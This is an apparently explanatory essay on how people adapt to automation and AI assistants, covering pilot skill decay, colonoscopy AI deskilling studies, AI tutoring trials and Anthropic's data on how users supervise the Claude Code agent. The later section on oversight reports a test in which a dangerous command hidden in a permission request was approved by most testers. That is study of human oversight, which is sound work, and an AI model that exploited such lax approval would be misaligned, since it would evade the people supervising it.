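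In test flights, pilots did not want to get within about 1.5 seconds of hitting the ground, so the designers set Auto-GCAS to act later than that, when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time are left. A pilot who is flying normally should hardly ever trigger it, and so has little reason to turn it off.

Airliners have a comparable system for traffic, which tells the crews of two converging aircraft to climb or descend. In 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller told the crew of a Tupolev to descend while their collision-avoidance system told them to climb. They followed the controller. The crew of the other aircraft followed their own system's instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided. Regulators afterwards clarified that the system's instruction takes priority over the controller's. The investigation exposed a conflict that crews could not resolve in a few seconds,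 but one collision cannot show how often crews disobey such instructions. Measuring that requires records of all the instructions, including those that crews followed without incident.

### Twenty years of mode confusion

In the 1990s, a Human Factors Team at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examined how crews dealt with automated cockpits. Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, describes one of the accidents that worried the team. The crew reduced thrust by hand, then engaged the autopilot, and did not realise it was adjusting the tail to push the nose up. This is an example of mode confusion, in which pilots are wrong about which mode the automation is in or do not understand what the current mode does.

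In 2006 government and industry set up a joint working group to find out how well airlines had dealt with such problems. Rosenkrans (2008) reported that the group expected to finish in 2009, but its final report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, came out in 2013. The group pooled accident and incident investigations, voluntary reports and observations of ordinary flights, and interviewed airlines and manufacturers. It did not follow particular pilots.

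Its members concluded that crews regularly correct problems before they become dangerous, and that the aviation system depends on their doing so. They also found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automation and hesitate to intervene, and that mode confusion and errors in programming the flight computer still occurred. Early researchers had already identified these errors. Familiarity had not eliminated them, although airlines had by then flown glass cockpits for about thirty years and most of their pilots were no longer beginners. The record provides little evidence on whether familiarity had made the errors rarer.

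### Flights on which nothing happens

Each kind of record in these studies captures a different part of what pilots do.

| Source | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questionnaires | Changes in opinion and in the habits pilots admit to | Habits they don't notice, and pilots who drop out |
| Line observation (an observer on an ordinary flight) | Errors, corrections and uneventful flights | Very rare events, and behaviour when nobody is watching |
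| Flight data recordings | Height, speed and control settings on every flight | Where pilots looked and why they acted |
| Voluntary incident reports | Pilots' own explanations of their errors | Errors nobody noticed or reported, and uneventful flights |
| Accident investigations | A detailed reconstruction of one flight | Similar flights that ended safely |

Follow-up interviews can improve some incident reports. *Advanced Cockpit Technology In the Real World* (Orlady, 1991) describes how NASA staff selected reports from pilots of automated aircraft and phoned the pilots with prepared questions. The calls added detail about the incidents, but the data still didn't include flights without incidents.

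Those flights matter because the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = flights × errors per flight × share of errors reported

A rise in error reports can mean that errors have become more frequent, less frequent or neither, depending on how many flights there were and what share of errors pilots reported. Suppose an airline receives 30 reports of wrongly entered altitudes in its first year with a new assistant and 45 in its third. If it flew 60,000 flights in the first year and 180,000 in the third, the rate of reports fell from 5 to 2.5 per 10,000 flights. But if pilots reported one error in five at first and, once such errors had become ordinary, only one in ten, the true error rate was 25 per 10,000 flights in both years.

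To study adaptation, an analyst also needs to know how experienced the pilots on uneventful flights were. *By the Book* (Bhana, 2010) surveyed pilots at a US airline about complacency, and about 77% of them had more than two years on their aircraft. If these experienced pilots filed 70 of every 100 incident reports in such a group, they would be filing about 30% fewer reports per person than the newer pilots, even though their larger share of the total might make it look as though long experience causes errors.

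Measuring how often crews fail to respond to a rare warning requires data from very many flights. If a terrain warning sounds on one flight in 5,000 and crews fail to respond to one warning in ten, there will be one failure in 50,000 flights, and an analyst would need records of about 500,000 flights to collect ten failures. Even then, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from about half the estimate to nearly twice it. A pilot who makes 500 flights a year would hear such a warning about once a decade, so most of what she learns about it will come from training and from other pilots.

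Leaving flying hours out of an accident study can delay a safety measure for years. Shapiro reports that an early version of Auto-GCAS worked in the 1990s, but that the Air Force halted the programme because of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study behind the decision contained no flying hours. He obtained them and rechecked the accident reports. Most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft had occurred because the pilot reacted too slowly or was incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. Auto-GCAS could help prevent such deaths.

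### Everyone around the pilot adapts too

The people who train, schedule and advise a pilot within an organisation are learning at the same time as the pilot. In a driving study, by contrast, the car and the briefing mostly stay the same while the driver changes, although the borrowed Volvos were an exception.

Continental adjusted its 757 training as it went along, and also wrote an automation philosophy and taught a course on it. The pilots who entered training there were more positive and less anxious than those in earlier field studies, which Wiener and colleagues attribute partly to the reputation automation had earned by then. These pilots were new to the glass cockpit, but not the same kind of beginner as the first 757 crews. In the F-16 squadrons, a pilot who arrived in the third year found Auto-GCAS in the curriculum and had probably seen the student's video before her first flight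 with it.

This makes it hard to attribute a change to personal experience. Suppose pilots who started in 2014 rated their trust at 5 out of 10 that year and at 8 in 2017. If pilots who started in 2017 also gave an 8 in their first month, three years of use had no habituation effect, and the rise came from the improved system, better training and colleagues' stories. Comparing new and experienced pilots requires ratings from first-time users in each year. Lyons combines the two groups in each year's results, and Wiener and colleagues enrolled only one cohort, so neither study allows this comparison.

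Procedures can also determine whether individual habits do harm. Bhana argues that good written guidance reduces complacency. If one pilot must say each mode change aloud and the other must confirm it, some checking continues even when both have come to trust the autopilot. But the second pilot may start confirming without checking, much as drivers learned to nudge the wheel to silence a reminder. Line observers could spot this by watching whether the second pilot looks at the display before answering.

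### Correction and dependence

One reading of this history is that experience corrects early misuse. The F-16 squadrons that flew with Auto-GCAS off went without a system that could have saved their pilots, but within three years trust had risen and engineers were fixing the nuisance fault. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust* describes the same change, from initial dislike to appreciation. Airline pilots also became more comfortable with the 757's automation the longer they flew with it.

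The other reading is that experience makes pilots dependent on automation. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, describes a vicious circle in which automation erodes skill and awareness, which creates a need for more automation. It mentions the phrase "children of the magenta line", which a senior pilot coined for younger colleagues who followed the computer's course line and lacked the confidence to fly without it. The paper argues that manufacturers and policymakers accepted that safety needed investment in human skill only after decades of investigations and advocacy, and that the problem has persisted since.

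Their main example is Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013. The pilots relied on the autothrottle to maintain speed and didn't realise that they had set it up wrongly, so the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air. This is a less clear case of dependence than it seems, because the captain at the controls was an experienced airline pilot but was still training on the Boeing 777. Over his career he had learned to expect automation to control the speed, but he had not yet learned when the 777's autothrottle would stop doing so. His long experience with automation and his inexperience with the 777 probably both contributed to the crash.

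Each source is also biased towards the conclusion it supports. Questionnaires reach pilots who still fly the aircraft, most of whom have had years of good results with it. Accident investigations start from flights on which reliance went wrong. Neither source can show whether reliance is going wrong more or less often over time.

Both readings can be true of different systems, and which one applies may depend on the feedback pilots get. When Auto-GCAS prevents a crash, the recording shows it, and the whole squadron hears about it. When it activates needlessly, the pilot feels it at once and complains. An autothrottle gives pilots much less to learn from, because it holds the speed on thousands of flights that look the same whether or not anyone was monitoring it. The advisory assistants now in trials also give pilots little feedback, because a flight diverted to a poorly chosen airport usually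 still lands safely, and other pilots don't hear about the mistake.

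## Performance after the assistant is taken away

Flight records and accident reports show what pilots do with automation, but rarely how well they would fly without it. To find out, someone has to test them with the automation switched off.

A safety evaluation should measure how well people perform without the assistant, because they have to take over when it can't be used. A pilot, for example, must be able to fly unaided when the assistant breaks down, when someone switches it off, and when a flight goes beyond the conditions its designers planned for.

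How much lost skill matters depends on how often people work without the assistant. Suppose pilots make 10 serious errors per 1,000 flights unaided and 2 with an assistant, and the assistant is unavailable on 1% of flights. The overall rate is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 10, or 2.08 per 1,000. If lack of practice triples the unaided rate to 30, the overall rate rises only to 2.28. But if the assistant is available on only half of flights, the same loss of skill raises the overall rate from 6 to 16, which is worse than the 10 errors per 1,000 flights the pilots would make if they had never had the assistant.

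This calculation assumes that the assistant becomes unavailable on ordinary flights. If this tends to happen on difficult flights, as Bainbridge argued, lost skill does more harm than calculated here.

### Hand-flying and the thinking that goes with it

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged about 17,800 flying hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (the climb away from an abandoned landing) with different amounts of automation. The copilot, who was working with the researchers, carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

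First the pilots flew by hand from the basic instruments, without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot where to steer. Only two of the 16 practised this even sometimes, but the group mostly stayed within limits. The main exception was speed control during the missed approach. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, pilots were off the assigned speed by more than 10 knots on 12 of 32 assignments, compared with 2 of 32 in the other.

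The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the computer, a skill none of them practised. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were on the route and what came next. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error.

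The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures.

| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Staying on course by hand during arrival | 1 of 48 |
| Holding assigned altitudes by hand during arrival | 5 of 48 |
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course without the computer | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the missed approach point without the computer | 7 of 16 |
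| Flying the missed approach heading without the computer | 6 of 16 |
| Holding altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |

All 16 pilots said that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five didn't compare it with the working ones, and all five strayed from their altitude. In the hardest failure, a blocked sensor made every airspeed reading wrong. Fifteen pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning sounded. Fourteen responded by lowering the nose, but only five added thrust, and half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

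Casner and colleagues conclude that hand-eye skills last well if pilots once learned them thoroughly, while the thinking that goes with flying fades without practice. Their data can't establish that the thinking fades, because the pilots hadn't taken the same test years earlier and there was no comparison group that flew without automation. The pilots might have made some of the same errors at any point in their careers. Support for the fading comes from a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. Their control of the aircraft had held up well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly.

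Pilots can exercise some of these skills while the automation is on, by following the flight and checking the computer's work. Casner and colleagues therefore asked pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Among the 16 pilots, those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56, 95% interval about 0.1 to 0.8). The researchers suspect that pilots who stop following the computer lose the skill, but easily distracted people may also navigate worse regardless of how they have used automation.

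### Measuring hand-flying more finely

In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues made the autopilot fail before an approach and had 57 Airbus pilots land by hand. The airline chose almost all of them at random and scheduled the session as part of their work, so the sample did not consist of confident volunteers.

The 27 long-haul captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, compared with 16.6 for the 30 short-haul first officers. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits of a licensing test. An exact test on those counts gives p = 0.07, which is weak evidence on its own. However, the captains' average tracking error was more than twice the first officers', a difference far too large to be due to chance.

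The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. *Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, dealt with part of this problem by testing 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy. Recent practice also predicted it better than total experience or time since flight school, so age and rank probably don't explain most of the gap. The study shows that pilots who seldom land by hand fly less accurately, but not how much of this is due to automation, because long-haul pilots both use a lot of automation and make few flights.

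These results are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only large deviations. A pilot can follow the approach path less accurately than she used to and still land safely. Casner and colleagues describe the lapses they saw in hand-flying as rustiness.

Pilots may not know that their skills have declined. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments alone. The pilots rated their skills highly but performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for a test with the automation off.

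Knowledge of the automation fades too. In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) compared eight airline pilots who had flown recently with eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight who had been away for 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of how the flight management system and autopilot modes work together seemed to fade more than knowledge of the basic flight controls. Half of the 24 pilots had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern, but this was no more common among those who had been away. If the researchers had tested only pilots who had been away, they might have blamed the absence for this trouble.

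### The Polish colonoscopy study

All of these pilots used conventional automation. For machine-learned AI, the best-known evidence on unaided skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to inspect the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspected growths on the video as the doctor works.

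Four Polish centres introduced this AI in late 2021 in a randomised trial that switched it on or off by date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

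| Examinations | With at least one adenoma found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), which means doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000. Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (interval 0.53 to 0.89).

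Most of the additional growths that doctors missed may have been less dangerous ones. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, 0.062 and 0.063, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a harmful change.

The table also shows how a trial could overstate the benefit of AI. A trial confined to the second period would show a gain of 3 points from AI, although the interval for that difference runs from about −1.5 to 7.5. Yet the same doctors had found more adenomas before they had the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI for this reason, because doctors in those trials also alternated between working with it and without it. If so, once doctors start to adapt to AI, their unaided results in a trial no longer fairly represent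 ordinary care.

### Explanations other than lost skill

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed capacity for other patients at the Polish centres, and the number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 in a period of similar length.

Doctors may have rushed, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took. But the suspended screening examinations had taken time too, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than these figures suggest. The change in patients is harder to dismiss, because many of the additional patients came from waiting lists and perhaps had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers did not know the reason for the examination in 35% of cases before the AI was introduced and 40% after. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which lowers detection, but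 more of them were men, which raises it.

The decline also varied by doctors' sex and by centre. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the interval for the men's change (−8.0 to 2.3 points) includes zero. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three months, with or without AI.

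The interval for the overall drop is probably too narrow as well, because it treats 1,443 examinations as independent although only 19 doctors performed them. The adjusted analysis allows for some doctors generally finding more adenomas than others, but this solves only part of the problem. The same problem affected the analysis of 63 simulator flights by 21 pilots.

Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience and are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had AI. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's markings could keep that habit when working without it.

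A missed adenoma is the same for the patient whether the doctor has lost a skill or stopped using it. The remedy may differ, though, because lost skill needs retraining while a lapsed habit might need only a reminder. A trial could distinguish the two by asking a randomly chosen group of doctors to search as thoroughly as they can on days without AI. If their detection rate immediately returned to its old level, they still had the skill.

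In one of several published replies to the study, a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors reallocate their skills when a tool takes over part of a task. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning every frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The general point is reasonable, but the Polish figures show no sign of a benefit from reallocation, since detection with the AI on was no better than it had been before hospitals introduced it.

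In the same correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry, conversely, that the study may have missed part of the harm because it did not count sessile serrated lesions, which look different from ordinary adenomas and take more effort to detect. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that this was possible, that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that the field now needs rigorous trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Budzyń study.

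### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

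| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Among the experienced doctors, the interval excludes a drop as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. But the Polish interval reaches 0.89, so a smaller drop would fit both studies.

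The two studies also measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI had been permanently removed, whereas the Polish doctors still had it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling might disappear once exposure ends. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so if the Polish doctors mainly missed tiny adenomas, the same lapse in Norway would barely have shown up.

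The less experienced doctors are a poor test of deskilling because they were still learning. The last phase came on average 17 months after the first, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations after losing access to the AI. The trial also had no comparison group working without AI over the same months, so it is not a randomised test of withdrawal.

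In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' unaided detection continued to improve after AI arrived, particularly among those who already detected many adenomas. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas and cancers in the examinations without AI, where the cancer rate was more than double the rate with AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths, but the study was observational, so differences between the patients could also have contributed. If AI does distract them, doctors can keep their unaided skill and still do worse on the dangerous cases when using it.

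### The first attempt without help

Averages over months can hide a brief drop in performance. Suppose a doctor normally finds adenomas in 28% of examinations. After losing the AI, she finds them in 18% of the first ten and then recovers completely. Her average over her first 100 examinations without the AI is 27%. The Norwegian trial was too small to distinguish that from 28%, so it could have missed such a drop.

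Whether a brief drop in performance matters depends on the job. A doctor whose AI is out of service for a month has time to readjust, but a pilot who loses an assistant during an engine failure may have only one attempt. A safety test of pilots should therefore withdraw the assistant without much warning and score the first attempt separately from later ones, which benefit from practice.

Performance can also drop after very short use. Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments on this. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes the first, in which 354 people worked on fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant for some of the problems, then did the rest without it. The control group worked on the same problems unaided. The researchers told participants that there was no penalty for wrong answers, so they treated a skipped problem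 as a sign that the person had stopped trying.

People who had just had access to AI performed worse and gave up more readily than the control group on the same unaided problems. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports this pattern in all three experiments, which covered mathematics and reading. Random assignment rules out differences between the people as the main explanation. Forgetting doesn't explain it either, because people don't lose their knowledge of fractions after a few minutes of help. Some participants may have resented losing the assistant or found the work tedious by comparison. The control group had also warmed up by solving the earlier problems themselves. These experiments show that withdrawal can immediately reduce effort and performance, but not how long the reduction lasts.

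### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

A learner who practises with an assistant can fail to acquire the skill in the first place. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics either without AI or with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, students with unrestricted access did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse in an exam without GPT-4.

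A negative skilling effect does not necessarily mean that anyone got worse. Suppose both groups score 40 on a test before the course, and afterwards the control group scores 60 and the AI group 50. The skilling effect is −10 points, even though the AI group gained 10. Without the earlier test, it would be unclear whether the AI group had learned less than the control group or forgotten what they already knew.

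How an employer should respond depends on whether a worker has lost a skill or never learned it. An experienced pilot who has become rusty may recover quickly with a refresher course, but that course would not teach the basics to a pilot who trained with an assistant from the beginning and may never have learned them. Casner and colleagues similarly warn that their finding on hand-flying may no longer hold if airlines reduce initial training in it.

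In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), the Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin randomly gave some programmers an AI assistant while they learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with the assistant understood the library less well afterwards and were not significantly faster on average. They did worse at reading code and finding faults in it, skills needed to check AI-written code. People who learn with an assistant may therefore be less able to supervise it than people who learn without one.

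We can't tell how common this is from records of how people use AI at work. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that such records show people using expertise they already have, not whether they are learning to do the work alone. A company could get excellent work for years from employees who learned the job before AI arrived, and discover that their successors can't do it alone only when they need to take over. Fan proposes linking usage records, with users' consent, to independent tests, and randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation.

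### Practice and design that preserve skill

The aviation studies suggest that pilots need to practise some skills more often than others. After their 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch and colleagues advised that pilots learn control of the aircraft very thoroughly and then practise it occasionally. Mental skills such as tracking position need more frequent practice, however well a pilot once learned them. If an airline only asks its pilots to steer by hand now and then, they mostly practise the skill that lasts longest.

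The practice also has to include the skill in question. Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots, 11 of whom sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. Casner and colleagues think this probably does little to maintain instrument-reading skills, because the flight director still calculates where to steer. Similarly, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in regular training handled the three failures no better than those who had not, possibly because their training covered only a few familiar failures.

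Lubold and colleagues recommend that pilots do a focused review of facts they have forgotten and practice skills in realistic situations. They also recommend teaching pilots to judge their own performance, because the pilots were sometimes wrong about what they had done. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest letting long-haul pilots sometimes fly short-haul routes, which would give them more landings without extra simulator sessions.

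These are mostly inferences from which skills were weak. None of these studies randomly assigned pilots to different practice schedules and tested them a year later, so they don't show whether a pilot needs an unaided approach every week or every three months.

Monitoring can also discourage pilots from practicing. Airlines use flight data recordings to spot deviations from normal flying, and Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear setting off an alert. Most survey participants thought simulator training alone was not enough. If an airline encourages hand-flying but questions pilots about every small deviation, they will probably do less of it.

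Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that endoscopists spend periods working with the AI off, as do Levartovsky and Kopylov. The Polish study is a reason to doubt that this is enough. Its doctors already did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, and unaided detection still fell. If the AI caused that fall, working without it part of the time did not prevent it. Doctors may also need to know how much they missed, which they don't learn from an ordinary day without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that hospitals track detection with and without AI separately, which would at least make a decline visible.

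Changing the assistant may work better for learners. Bastani and colleagues tested a second tutor that gave students hints instead of complete answers. It also improved their work during practice, and their mathematics exam results were close to those of the control group, who had practised alone. The design thus prevented most of the harm but did not improve learning. Shen and Tamkin also found that programmers who stayed mentally engaged, for example by asking the AI to explain concepts, learned more than those who handed over the task. The programmers chose how to use the AI, so those who learned more may simply have been more motivated.

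In safety-critical work, hints can be the wrong kind of help. A pilot with a failing engine needs the information at once and shouldn't have to work it out from hints. The same system could give hints in training and full answers on the job, but then the training has to include enough unaided work to build the skill.

When an assistant improves people's work, practice without it produces worse results. The share of examinations in which the less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps was 7.6 percentage points higher with AI than before it. If the AI caused all of that gain, one of these doctors who switched it off for one examination in ten would find polyps in about eight fewer patients per 1,000. The experienced doctors detected no more with AI than without it, so the same practice would have caused no loss in detection that the trial could measure.

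## Language-model assistants: usage records and trials lasting weeks

Companies that run language models can record what people do with them in each session, which gives researchers evidence they seldom had for cockpits. The records cover hundreds of thousands of people doing their own work. But those people decide how much to use the assistant and when to give up on it, so it is hard to tell how using it has affected them. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the assistant at random, but they are much smaller and last weeks or months, and some researchers now struggle to recruit people who will work without AI.

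### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands for a programmer. When Anthropic studied its use in late 2025 and early 2026, users had to approve each action by default but could turn on full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by how many sessions they had completed. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

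| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

The second row suggests an explanation for the first other than growing complacency. A user asked to approve each step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so she has little reason to interrupt, while a user who lets the agent run has to watch it and step in. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent and haven't necessarily stopped supervising it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025), which observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99, likewise describes people who use agents while keeping control of the work.

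But interruptions are an imperfect measure of oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in only 32%. In 17%, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If new and experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, interruptions that add context or correct the agent rise from about 1.6% of turns among new users to 2.9% among experienced ones. The Decoder, a technology news site, gave the increase less weight than Anthropic did, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

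The change in supervision may not explain the whole increase either. Suppose all sessions have the same number of turns, and users interrupt auto-approved turns at one fixed rate and other turns at another. Users would then have to interrupt 21% of auto-approved turns and only 1% of the others for the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approval rises from 20% to 40%. A gap that large is possible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges.

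Anthropic also warns that software work is unusually easy to supervise, because programmers can run and test code before releasing it. Checking an agent's legal or medical work may take as much expertise as doing the work, so watching the agent and stepping in could work less well in those fields.

### What an approval is worth

How much safety users give up when they stop approving actions depends on how carefully they reviewed them before. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. Because most commands are safe, that figure doesn't show by itself how carefully users review requests. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they don't approve everything.

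A better test had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

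This decline resembles the complacency that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh produced in about 20 minutes with automated engine monitoring. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different testers, not the same person early and late. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and might have read requests more carefully on their own projects. Anthropic published the figures to justify a product change. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans run in a mode where an automated check replaces most approvals.

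Even so, the result makes the shift among experienced users seem less alarming. If a user late in a session would refuse only 5 of every 100 dangerous commands, she loses little protection when she is no longer asked to approve them. Watching protects her only to the extent that she interrupts dangerous actions in time, and the interruption rate does not measure how often she would.

### Whether heavy users were different from the start

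The comparison between new and experienced users could mislead even if every figure in it is accurate, because people who like to delegate may be more likely to keep using a coding agent. Suppose 1,000 people sign up, of whom 800 are cautious and auto-approve 10% of their sessions, and 200 are delegators who auto-approve 60%. No one's rate changes over time, but 5% of the cautious users and 30% of the delegators reach 750 sessions. The average auto-approval rate would then be 20% among new users and 40% among those who reach 750 sessions, even though no individual user had changed.

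| | Cautious users | Delegators | Average auto-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At sign-up | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| At 750 sessions | 40 | 60 | 40% |

These invented numbers reproduce Anthropic's result without any user adapting. The real experienced users were certainly unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day, weekends included. An analyst could separate the two explanations by checking how often the users who reached 750 sessions had used auto-approval in their first 50. If the rate was already 40%, those users hadn't changed.

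*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compares people who had signed up for Anthropic's chat assistant at least six months earlier with all other users, using conversations from one week in February 2026. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. Because the two groups brought different tasks, the report also compares users within the same narrow type of task, which reduces the gap to about 3 points. After also adjusting for the model, the type of use and the country, the gap is about 4 points.

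Longer-standing users' choice of easier tasks therefore doesn't fully explain the gap. But even among people doing the same task, the longer-standing users may be more skilled or motivated, and those who had poor results may have left. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities. Time since sign-up is also a rough measure of practice, because people can have an account and seldom use it.

Another possible explanation for better results after a year of use is that the user has learned more about her field, rather than about the assistant. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, with Claude rating how well the user understood the task. Success was verified by evidence such as passing tests in 15% of sessions rated novice, compared with 28–33% of those rated intermediate or higher. But Claude rated expertise and success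 from the same transcript, so a session that went well may have made the user look more expert. The sessions also came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, which is too few to show anyone improving.

The records also show changes in different directions. Experienced Claude Code users delegate more, but longer-standing chat users are less likely to give an instruction and leave the rest to Claude, and more likely to work through several rounds with it. Anthropic had expected the opposite. The products may explain part of the difference, since Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, which gave its users an obvious setting to switch off.

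Records from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, raise the same problem. Cursor found that senior developers accept a larger share of its agent's edits than junior developers do. The acceptance rate rises by about 6%, relative to the average, for each standard deviation of additional work experience. But this is experience with programming, not with the agent, so a senior developer using the agent for the first time counts as experienced.

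Researchers can control for differences between users by following the same projects before and after they adopt a tool and comparing them with similar projects that don't adopt it. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) did this for open-source projects that adopted Cursor. Development sped up at first, but the gain faded, while the code stayed more complex than before. A developer who judged the tool by its first month would have seen most of the benefit and little of the harm. Because the study followed projects rather than individual programmers, it can't show whether the programmers had become less careful or had just produced more code than they could tidy up.

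### Sixteen developers and a dispute about practice

The best-known experiment on experienced users comes from METR, a US non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers list tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each between February and June 2025.

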